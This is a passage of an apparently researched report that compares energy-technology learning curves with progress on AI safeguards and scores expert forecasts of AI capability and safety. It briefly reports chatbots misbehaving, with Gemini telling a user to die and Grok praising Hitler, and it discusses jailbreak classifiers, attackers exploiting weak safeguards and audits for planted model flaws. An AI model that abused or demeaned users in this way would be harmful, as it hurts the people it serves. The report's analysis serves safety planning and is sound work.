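The comparison gets about four-fifths of the weight in every row. If the tests stayed this noisy, the safeguard would need about 17 yearly changes on record before its own history counted as much as the comparison.

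Like the hindcast records, published collections of learning rates over-represent technologies that improved. *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) mentions a survey of 100 studies in which costs generally fell 6% to 40% per doubling, but the survey left out studies that found price increases.

### Why some designs improve faster

It would be better to choose a comparison for a reason, and the trial-and-error model by McNerney and colleagues suggests what to look for. With more than one part, each attempt at improvement works like this:

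1. The engineer picks a part at random.
2. A table called a design structure matrix lists the parts that depend on it. Counting the chosen part, there are d of them.
3. Each of the d parts gets a new cost, drawn at random.
4. If the d parts now cost less in total, the engineer keeps all the changes. Otherwise the old design stays.

Suppose every cost in the allowed range is equally likely. With a single part, as before, halving the cost halves the chance of success. If a change affects three parts, all three new costs have to be low together, so halving the cost cuts the chance to an eighth. Each further halving then takes eight times as many total attempts. That is three doublings, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

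The other quantity in the model, γ, describes how rare low-cost parts are. The chance that a random new part costs less than c is proportional to c^γ, so with γ = 2, halving c cuts that chance to a quarter. The exponent 1/(γd) assumes that every part affects the same number of others. When that number varies, the design complexity, d*, replaces d. With γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% for d* = 1, 29% for d* = 2, about 20% for d* = 3 and 7% for d* = 10.

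The total number of parts doesn't affect this eventual rate, but it does affect how long the design takes to reach it. The full formula is

c(t) = c(0) · (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd*))

and t₀ is larger for designs with more parts. After t₀ attempts, the exponent an analyst would measure is still only half its final value. For a design with γd* = 3, that means a learning rate of 11% instead of about 20%, so a short record from a method's early years could make it look much less promising than it is.

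In real designs, some parts are harder to improve than others, and one difficult part can slow the improvement of the whole design. For each part, there is a minimum number of parts that must be disturbed to improve it, and d* is the largest of these minimums. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which this number was 4 for the worst part and 2 for the next worst. The easy parts soon became cheap, leaving the worst one as most of the cost. Attempts to improve it nearly always failed, so the total cost barely moved for long stretches, then dropped sharply when an attempt succeeded. In another design, four parts tied for worst, and their separate drops in cost averaged out into a fairly steady decline.

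Five data points from the first design would be nearly useless. They might all fall on a flat stretch and give a learning rate of zero, or span a jump and give one that is far too high.

McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their model by calculating d* from real design matrices and comparing it with historical learning rates, but γ is hard to measure separately. They also assume that engineers search blindly and that the links between parts never change. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to which technologies resemble each other, but nobody could use it to calculate a rate for debate or interpretability.

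### Solar modules and nuclear reactors

Solar modules and nuclear reactors both make electricity, but their cost records are very different. Healey collected cost records for a range of energy technologies and tried to remove the effect of unit size. A bigger boiler usually costs less per megawatt, so a switch to bigger boilers can look like learning.

| Technology | Fall in cost per doubling of capacity | After removing the effect of unit size |
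|---|---|---|
| Geothermal power | 29% | 35% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 12% |
| Heat pumps | 14% | 25% |
| Coal plants | 13% | 5% |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 8% | 5% |
| Nuclear, OECD countries | 6% | 2% |
| Wind turbines, US | 4% | 2% |
| Sulphur scrubbers | −19% | −18% |
| Nuclear, France | −28% | −30% |
| Nuclear, US | −76% | −77% |

The median across the full set drops from 6.5% to 2.4%. These figures are rough because the report had only limited review, some of the curves fit very poorly, as Healey acknowledges, and a few outliers have a lot of influence. Still, given these figures, 16% looks high as a typical rate.

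*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) finds that technologies with smaller units tend to have higher learning rates. Small units give manufacturers more chances to repeat the work, and cheaper products generally contain fewer parts, which fits McNerney and colleagues' model. The pattern is weak, though, as unit size accounts for only a third of the variation in learning rates. The paper also isn't fully independent evidence, because Healey is a co-author. Geothermal plants are large but had a higher learning rate than solar modules in Healey's data, and factories make wind turbines by the thousand, but their costs fell only 4% to 8% per doubling.

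Customisation may explain some of the rest. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt sort technologies by design complexity and by how much each installation must be adapted to its users or site. According to an IIT Delhi account of the work, very complex technologies are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so refining them is slow.

Researchers still disagree about why nuclear costs rose. American reactors changed as regulators demanded more safety. Yeh and Rubin cite a study that found builders learned a great deal from experience between 1979 and 1988, but new rules raised construction costs by more than this learning lowered them. Running costs rose about 11% a year from 1975 to 1987, again mainly because of safety rules. A 1988 reactor was a different product from a 1975 one, so a curve fitted to both combines the effects of worse value and higher standards.

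Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* finds that real costs rose substantially even in France, where the programme had central decision-making, standard designs, stable regulation and short construction times. But *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses construction costs that the French state auditor had since published and concludes that earlier studies overestimated the increase. Newer and larger reactors did cost more, but builders got better at repeating the same size and type. Healey's −28% relies on Grubler's cost data, so it is probably too pessimistic.

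The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* rejects the idea that nuclear power has "intrinsic negative learning", which would mean that people get worse at building reactors as they build more of them. The French evidence suggests a more plausible explanation, that builders learn from each design and then lose part of the benefit by moving to a harder one. A forecaster who looked only at costs across the whole programme would miss this learning.

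### Scrubbers, and markets that regulation creates

Pollution controls are the closest energy analogue to many AI safeguards because both add costs to a product mostly for the benefit of other people. A power company installs a sulphur scrubber because the law requires it, and gets nothing it can sell from the scrubber except perhaps some gypsum. Solar panels are a weaker comparison because households buy them to get cheaper electricity.

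Demand for scrubbers closely tracked regulation. American regulations from 1971 let new coal plants comply by burning low-sulphur coal, but a 1979 revision in effect required a scrubber on every new plant. Germany required scrubbers on existing large plants in the 1980s. A companion paper, *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004), reports that the strictness of regulation seemed to be a key influence on how much inventors did and what they worked on.

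To compare like with like, Rubin and colleagues always priced a scrubber that removes 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur. Construction costs fell 11% with each doubling of worldwide capacity. For a similar technology that removes nitrogen oxides, they fell 12%. Projected running costs fell faster, by roughly 22% and 28%, although the second figure is an upper limit because early estimates assumed that the catalyst would last only about a year. None of these rates reflects the improvement in scrubbers, which now remove 98% or 99% of the sulphur dioxide.

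But the scrubber curve starts with a 1976 cost study, after a difficult first few years. According to Yeh and Rubin, developers had assumed they could use cheap materials and easily control problems such as corrosion and scale. Early scrubbers kept breaking down, and redesigning them raised costs as much as fivefold. Costs didn't begin to fall until the 1980s. If costs fall 11% with each doubling of installed capacity, reversing a fivefold increase takes about 14 doublings, but capacity doubled only about ten times between 1969 and 2010.

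This partly explains why Healey's series, which covers those years, shows costs rising 19% per doubling. Prices also jumped near the end. An industry survey in Power Magazine put 2008 project costs about 28% above those in a survey using late-2006 data. So scrubbers give two priors with opposite signs, depending on whether the record includes the period when they didn't work properly.

For alignment, the lower rate may suit a new method, and the higher rate a method that has held up under serious testing. Many image defences looked cheap and effective until someone attacked them properly. The first scrubbers also looked cheap and effective until they had to run every day.

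Climate modellers at an Austrian institute applied the scrubber rate of 12% per doubling to carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from exhaust gases and had almost no record of its own. In one scenario, the carbon tax needed to stabilise the climate was 67% lower in 2050 than with no learning. Yeh and Rubin later pointed out that nobody had built a capture system at the scale the cost estimates assumed, and that costs might rise at first, as they had for scrubbers.

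They also describe a more careful approach, which is to split the new technology into components and borrow a rate for each. Suppose half the cost initially comes from a part that gets 26% cheaper per doubling and half from one that gets 5% cheaper. The total falls by an average of 13% per doubling over the first five doublings, but only 8% over the next five, because the second part makes up most of the cost by then. A single borrowed rate would miss this slowdown. An AI company could do the same for the refusals, classifiers and human reviewers that make up a safeguard, if it knew what each one cost.

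### Research on AI capability

AI capability research has the most in common with alignment in who does the work and how. Both fields employ similar people, who write code and run experiments on the same kinds of network. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures progress in capability research by the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, here called r. Software twice as efficient needs half the computing for the same result, so r is Wright's exponent with computing in place of cost.

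Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and used the number of researchers in each field as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | r | Fall in computing or data needed, per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 43% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 53% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 | 67% |
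| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 91% |

For image recognition, r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also estimates an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, but puts little trust in that figure. It divides the algorithms' median improvement, 28% a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, roughly 7% a year. After allowing for new capabilities and for improvements that build on one another, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole.

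Forethought modeled whether AI systems that did all the research could keep speeding up their own progress on a fixed stock of chips. In this model they could if r is above 1, which means each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last. Since each doubling also lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, the next one takes less time. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

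Sceptics mostly object that progress depends on hardware. Researchers' computing power grew substantially in every year for which Epoch measured progress, so some of the gains may have come from better hardware, which is the same objection Nordhaus raised. If growing computing power accounted for half of the image-recognition estimate, r would be 0.7 instead of 1.4, which is below the threshold. Larger computers may also have made new easy discoveries possible, and researchers would run out of these on fixed hardware. Training a new model also takes months, even if somebody comes up with the idea quickly.

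Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Forethought also argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. It still lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, or a 29% to 75% fall in computing per doubling of research. Forethought's adjustments in both directions are judgements, so the measured fields are a better source for a prior than its final range.

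Even at 29%, this looks faster than almost any energy technology, but computing needs and failure rates are different quantities. A scaling law can convert one into the other. For robust image classifiers, each doubling of computing removes only about 8% of the reducible loss. If better methods are worth 1.4 doublings of computing for each doubling of research, the loss falls by

1 − 0.92^1.4 ≈ 11%

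per doubling. The actual record on CIFAR-10, with no floor, was a fall in robust error of 11% to 13% per doubling of papers. The agreement may be luck, because loss isn't error and papers aren't researchers. But it suggests that alignment research could be just as productive as capability research and still reduce failures slowly, if failures respond weakly to computing.

### Matching alignment methods to comparisons

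No alignment method resembles any one energy technology in every respect, so the table gives the closest match for each of the features that seem to affect learning rates most.

| Method | Relevant features | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jailbreak classifiers | An extra layer that a company can replace without retraining the model | Sulphur scrubbers |
| Computing needed to run those classifiers | The same result for less computing | AI capability software |
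| Adversarial training and trained refusals | One change to the network can affect everything else it does | A design with a high d* |
| Debate and other oversight methods | Need adapting to each task and each new model | Nuclear reactors |
| Descriptions of neurons | Millions of similar small jobs that AI can do | Solar modules |
| Audits for hidden flaws | One part that nobody understands can hide the flaw | A design with one bottleneck |

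The scrubber rate might apply to classifiers' needless refusals at a given level of protection, where the match is good. Applying it to the number of successful attacks would be risky, because attackers keep learning, which makes the match poor. Scrubber makers also had a legal target of up to 90% removal to design for, while AI companies don't yet agree on what counts as a serious jailbreak.

With trained refusals and adversarial training, retraining a network to refuse more dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones too, so an attempt succeeds only if several things improve together or at least don't get worse. This is what a high d* means, and it argues for a low prior. McNerney and colleagues' model predicts faster progress when engineers reduce the links between parts. One way to do that is to move protection out of the network and into a separate classifier, which mostly avoids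 this difficulty.

Oversight resembles nuclear power in that progress on one design may not carry over to the next, although researchers can test a debate protocol in an afternoon and can't do that with a reactor. Anthropic's agents improved very quickly on one pair of small models, but the method that the researchers then tried on a production model brought no clear gain. French builders similarly learned within one reactor type and lost ground when they moved to the next. If companies replace their models every few months, the learning rate on a fixed test is too optimistic a prior for oversight in use.

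Writing neuron descriptions is the closest to mass production. The work is repetitive, AI agents can do most of it, and a better way of writing one description improves all the others. The solar rate is a sensible prior for the cost of a description as long as researchers keep to the same unit of analysis, which they haven't so far. It is of little use for predicting progress in audits. An auditor who understands 97% of a model may still miss a flaw in the other 3%, and audits could improve very little for years, then suddenly improve when a new method explains that part.

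Audits also show why failure rates don't fit McNerney and colleagues' model as well as costs do. The model works for any quantity that adds up across the parts of a design. The cost of a solar module is the sum of its parts' costs, so cheaper glass lowers the total even if the silicon stays expensive. But an attacker who needs only one way in will use the weakest part of a safeguard, so improving all the other parts may not lower the failure rate.

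## How expert forecasts of energy, AI capability and AI safety have scored

When a method's record is too short to fit a curve and there is no good comparison, planners usually ask experts. Researchers have scored many dated forecasts of energy costs and AI capability against what happened, but far fewer of progress in AI safety.

### Energy costs

Expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists estimate a future quantity and say how likely different values are. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert elicitation with four methods that extrapolate past costs using either Wright's law or the time trend. They took forecasts from various years, going back at most ten years, and checked them against actual costs in 2019. They had enough data for six technologies: nuclear electricity,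 solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues don't conclude that models are better in general. They note that they could compare only a few technologies and that some of the experts' ranges included the observed cost, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

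The median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* quotes Elena Verdolini, one of the researchers, as saying that costs had fallen faster than predicted from either historical data or expert opinion. But the six results come from one sector and one decade, and the same climate policies may have lowered the costs of several technologies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

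Forecasts of wind energy costs show how large such a miss can be. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports a 2015 survey of 163 specialists on the levelised cost of wind energy, the lifetime cost of a project per unit of electricity. This cost can fall even if turbines cost just as much to install, because bigger turbines generate more. The specialists' median forecast was a fall of 24% to 30% by 2030, and they gave a 10% chance to a fall of more than 40%.

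By 2019, the cost of onshore wind had fallen 28% to 36% from its 2014 level, and the cost of offshore wind had fallen 28% to 49%. Costs fell about as much in those five years as the experts had expected them to fall in fifteen, and were below even the path to which the experts had given a 10% chance. The survey team had asked the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials. Both fell, but correcting for this closes only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual costs. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) concludes that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong.

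An experience curve would have done no better than the experts. Onshore wind's long-run learning rate was 10% to 20% per doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 it was 35% to 46%. Offshore costs had been rising in some of the data before 2014, so a fitted curve would probably have predicted further increases, whereas the experts expected costs to fall.

The experts who came closest in 2015 had predicted lower costs than their colleagues and had given wider ranges. The wider ranges are probably the more useful lesson, because optimists will always look like good forecasters after costs fall steeply.

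When the team surveyed 140 experts in 2020, the experts expected costs to fall 37% to 49% by 2050. This was roughly the same percentage decline as in the 2015 forecasts, but from a much lower starting point, so their cost estimates for 2050 were about half those made in 2015. Their median forecast for onshore wind implied a learning rate of about 13%, back within the old range.

### When energy experts expected too much

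Forecasts have erred in both directions. *Presenting the Future* (Gross, Heptonstall and colleagues, 2013) reviewed cost forecasts for six electricity technologies after British power costs had risen, when most forecasters had expected them to fall. Nuclear costs had tended to rise in Europe and the United States. Estimates for carbon capture rose as engineers made the designs more detailed. Offshore wind got more expensive in the 2000s, partly because developers moved into deeper water, which early forecasts had not fully allowed for. BIEE's *Predicting future electricity generating costs*, a summary of the work, reports that past studies tended to be too optimistic.

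In a companion paper on nuclear power, UKERC (2013) finds that forecasters sharply raised their near-term cost estimates in the mid-2000s. They still expected costs to fall in the long run, but to a level at least £500,000 per megawatt higher than earlier forecasts had predicted.

Forecasters therefore misjudged offshore wind costs in both directions within about fifteen years. They may have done the same with electrolysers. Five of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues studied were cheaper in 2019 than forecast, so at least one of the two electrolyser types must have been. But CleanTechnica's *Major organizations low cost estimates on hydrogen electrolyzer systems indefensible* (2025) argues that the main agencies' 2020 projections for electrolyser systems were far too low, and that the agencies have raised them every year since. CleanTechnica is a trade publication with strong opinions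 about hydrogen, but both findings could be right because a complete system includes much more than the cells. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which forecasts for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Forecasts may be more accurate when experts rate a technology's features instead of predicting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study that asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then matched the ratings to learning rates from similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Similarly, an alignment researcher could probably judge how many parts of a model a new safeguard disturbs more reliably than how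 often it will fail in 2030.

### A contest with one safety question

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest to forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. Three tested capability, and the fourth tested safety by measuring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the image test with the 8/255 limit. The contest is a rare case of the same people forecasting capability and safety under the same rules. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would achieve on each benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years. Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, ran the contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark.

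The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both how far off they were about the 2022 results and how unlikely they had considered those results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Far upper tail |
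| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above the middle, but plausible |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Below the middle, but plausible |

The forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise by about six points, and it rose by 43. Their robustness forecast missed by less than four points. It was also sensible, because it implied that robust error would fall by about 11%, close to the average annual decline between 2018 and 2025. But the contest's first year came during a two-year stretch when nobody improved the robustness record. A classifier passed the forecast level of 70.4% in early 2023, less than a year late.

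A forecast for a single date is a poor test when progress comes in jumps, and the MATH miss shows this. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed, and the previous record was only about 7%. If Google had published a day later, MATH would have come in below the forecast, and Steinhardt would have recorded fast progress on one benchmark and progress that was slow or close to expectations on the other three.

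Still, this doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had given a 50% score by mid-2022 almost no chance. The contest's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but that doesn't explain the miss either. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a wider distribution might have captured the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast MATH separately with no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

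The original forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2025 was a little over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. The actual score reached that level three years early and was 69.6% by June 2023.

By then, Steinhardt and others had made new forecasts, which *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores. Steinhardt's own forecasts did well. They were slightly too high for MATH, where the 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low for MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well or a little better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly missed MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that simply combining two existing techniques would give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

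That review covered only MATH and MMLU. As a rough illustration for robustness, suppose someone had extended the contest's first-year forecast by assuming that robust error would fall by the same percentage each year. They would have predicted robust accuracy of about 74% in 2023, 77% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The best results in those years were 71%, 74% and 75%, so the predictions would have been too high every year, but only by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The actual forecasters may have expected something different for those years.

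### The capability record since 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on general questions. At first, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that scores on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% by 2024. They seem to have missed the result that had just raised the record to 50%, and they revised their forecasts upwards later in the tournament.

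The institute scored the tournament in 2025. On four AI questions (three benchmarks and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and AI experts 8.6% likely.

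A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tested a different crowd. Epoch AI reports that its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They made these forecasts around the end of 2024:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
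| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast owes a lot to when people answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The survey therefore combines an early group that badly underestimated a year's progress with a later group that had already seen much of it.

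Some forecasts were too fast. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

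The 65% figure is based on averages for each category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the category figure because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. One shortfall also arose because the scenario's writers lowered their baseline estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which made the later figures look further behind.

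*2025 in AI predictions* collects predictions about 2025 made in earlier years and finds that most overestimated AI's abilities. It notes that this is probably because people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to publish predictions about it. Whether any collection of forecasts runs too high or too low depends partly on who chose to make them.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, reported in Planned Obsolescence having forecast benchmark scores somewhat too high and revenue much too low for 2025. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best agent then had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

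A month later, a new model reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure by December would be over 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Capability forecasts are getting harder to score because models are becoming too capable for the tests, which is also why safety tests stop working.

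*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which checks predictions part-way through the year, also reports mixed results. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, after failing the hardest problem the year before. But no model could yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic of the genre.

*AI 2027* described a scenario of unusually fast progress, so actual progress could fall short of it without being slow. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest's respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else, and even they predicted only about half the revenue that the three companies reached.

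### Dated forecasts and targets for safety

Few people have made safety forecasts precise enough to score. Forecasts about danger are more common and easy to confuse with safety forecasts. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. This was a capability forecast, because it concerned what models could help an attacker do. A safety forecast would predict how well the safeguards would work.

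*AI 2027* includes one prediction about safety in practice. It expected that by late 2025, deployed models would no longer behave as badly unprompted as some had in 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" incident of 2025, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The incident would mean the prediction was too optimistic, but the project is unsure how much it counts because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

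Companies have more often set targets than made forecasts. A target states what an organisation will try to achieve, which may not be what anyone there expects. Managers sometimes set targets they will probably miss, because they think this will make people work harder. Targets also have no probabilities attached, so there is no way to score how confident anyone was.

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by July 2027. It called the goal very ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left, and now looks unlikely to meet the goal. Missing it wouldn't by itself show that the problem was harder than OpenAI thought in 2023, because the company didn't continue the effort as planned.

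Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set another target in the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The nearest measure we have is the search for planted flaws, where the best success rate so far is 59%, which is arguably "most" but hardly reliable. The deadline is weeks away if "by 2027" means the start of that year, and about a year away if it means the end.

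In the same essay, Amodei comes closer to a forecast, writing that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Scorers could in principle check this between 2030 and 2035, but they would first have to agree on what counts as dependable.

This leaves one numerical safety forecast with a clear result, the CIFAR-10 question for 2022. That forecast was too optimistic, but an unbiased forecaster would be too optimistic on a single question about half the time. By contrast, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) draws on 69 resolved questions from just one set of AI forecasts. The table counts each technology, benchmark or separate prediction as one question.

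| Domain | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Costs of six technologies in 2019 | Below the median forecasts for five of six | Progress mostly underestimated | 6 |
| Energy | Wind costs to fall 24–30% by 2030 | Fell 28–49% by 2019 | Progress underestimated | 2 |
| Energy | Nuclear and offshore wind costs to fall in the 2000s | Rose | Progress overestimated | 2 |
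| AI capability | Steinhardt's contest, June 2022 | Two far above forecast, one slightly above | Progress underestimated | 3 |
| AI capability | Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Outcomes given 9.7% by superforecasters and 24.6% by experts | Progress underestimated | 4 |
| AI capability | AI Digest benchmarks for 2025 | Two well above forecast, two very close, one below | Mixed | 5 |
| AI capability | *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Progress overestimated | 15 |
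| AI safety | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of 70.4% in June 2022 | 66.6% | Progress overestimated | 1 |
| AI safety | No more extreme incidents by late 2025 | One disputed counterexample | Unclear | 1 |
| AI safety | OpenAI and Anthropic targets for 2027 | Not yet due | None, as these are not forecasts | 0 |

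## Why forecasts of capability and of safety might err in opposite directions

The hypothesis is that AI capability exceeds experts' median forecasts more than half the time, while safety methods fall short of the same experts' median forecasts more than half the time. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2022) reported this pattern in the first year of his forecasting contest.

If forecasters expected safety methods to improve very slowly, and they did, that would not support the claim that capability and safety forecasts err in opposite directions. Opposite errors are also harder to explain than they seem, because several of the proposed causes would push both kinds of forecast in the same direction.

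### Expecting too little capability

The simplest explanation is spending. If companies spend more on chips and researchers than forecasters assume, capability will exceed forecasts even if everyone knows exactly what a dollar of research buys. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for AI companies' 2025 revenue was about half the true figure. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold that year, while many respondents had extrapolated twofold or threefold growth. Revenue pays for some investment and attracts more, though it is not a direct measure of it.

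The MATH benchmark supports this explanation less. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* breaks down the 18-point gain in the year to June 2023. About 5 points came from a bigger model, 2 from more training data, 4 from a better balance between the two, and 8 from training on step-by-step solutions, with a point lost elsewhere. Steinhardt had forgotten to allow for the extra data but still predicted a score that was slightly too high.

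Investment could also explain why forecasts of safety might be too optimistic, if safety gets less of it than forecasters assume. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that people have put less effort into developing scalable oversight than Greenblatt had hoped.

People also underestimate exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told 227 people, nearly all of them Swiss university students, about a country with 974 cases of a disease and asked them to guess the number 30 days later. The right answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among those told that cases grew 26% a day, and 256,000 among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The guesses were low even though over 80% of each group thought that most other participants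 had guessed too low.

Logarithmic graphs help people forecast exponential growth. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest-growing epidemic, the estimates were about right on a logarithmic scale but well short on a linear one. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* suggests that longer records don't help. It reports that people typically continue a series as if its growth exponent were less than a fifth of the true one, so they would expect a quantity about to grow tenfold to grow by a factor of about 1.6 at most.

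Professional forecasters are used to logarithmic axes, so their errors are probably smaller than those in these experiments. The bias should also matter most for quantities with no upper limit. That fits the AI Digest survey, in which respondents were fairly close on most benchmarks, which have a maximum score, but far too low on revenue.

Safety is often measured by a failure rate, which falls as safety improves. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudge falling series much less than rising ones. The remaining error could go in either direction. Suppose a failure rate fell from 40% to 20% last year and will halve again to 10%. Someone who extends the straight line will predict zero, which is too optimistic, while someone who underestimates the rate of change might predict 14%, which is too pessimistic. There is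 evidence for both habits. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that people's average estimates of cases over the past five days were close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Forecasters anchor when they stay too close to a number they have just seen. Hypermind displayed the current scores in Steinhardt's contest, and one participant later suspected that this had pulled less informed forecasters' predictions down. The AI Digest survey showed respondents a revenue figure that was months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that with the right starting figure, the respondents' growth assumptions would have produced a revenue forecast of at most $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

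Scores on a new test may also be low only because few people have tried it. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 review pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Anchoring should make safety forecasts too low as well, but the contest's robustness forecast, made on the same website, was too high.

Some experts may expect faster progress than they are willing to predict publicly. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir, in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, says that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

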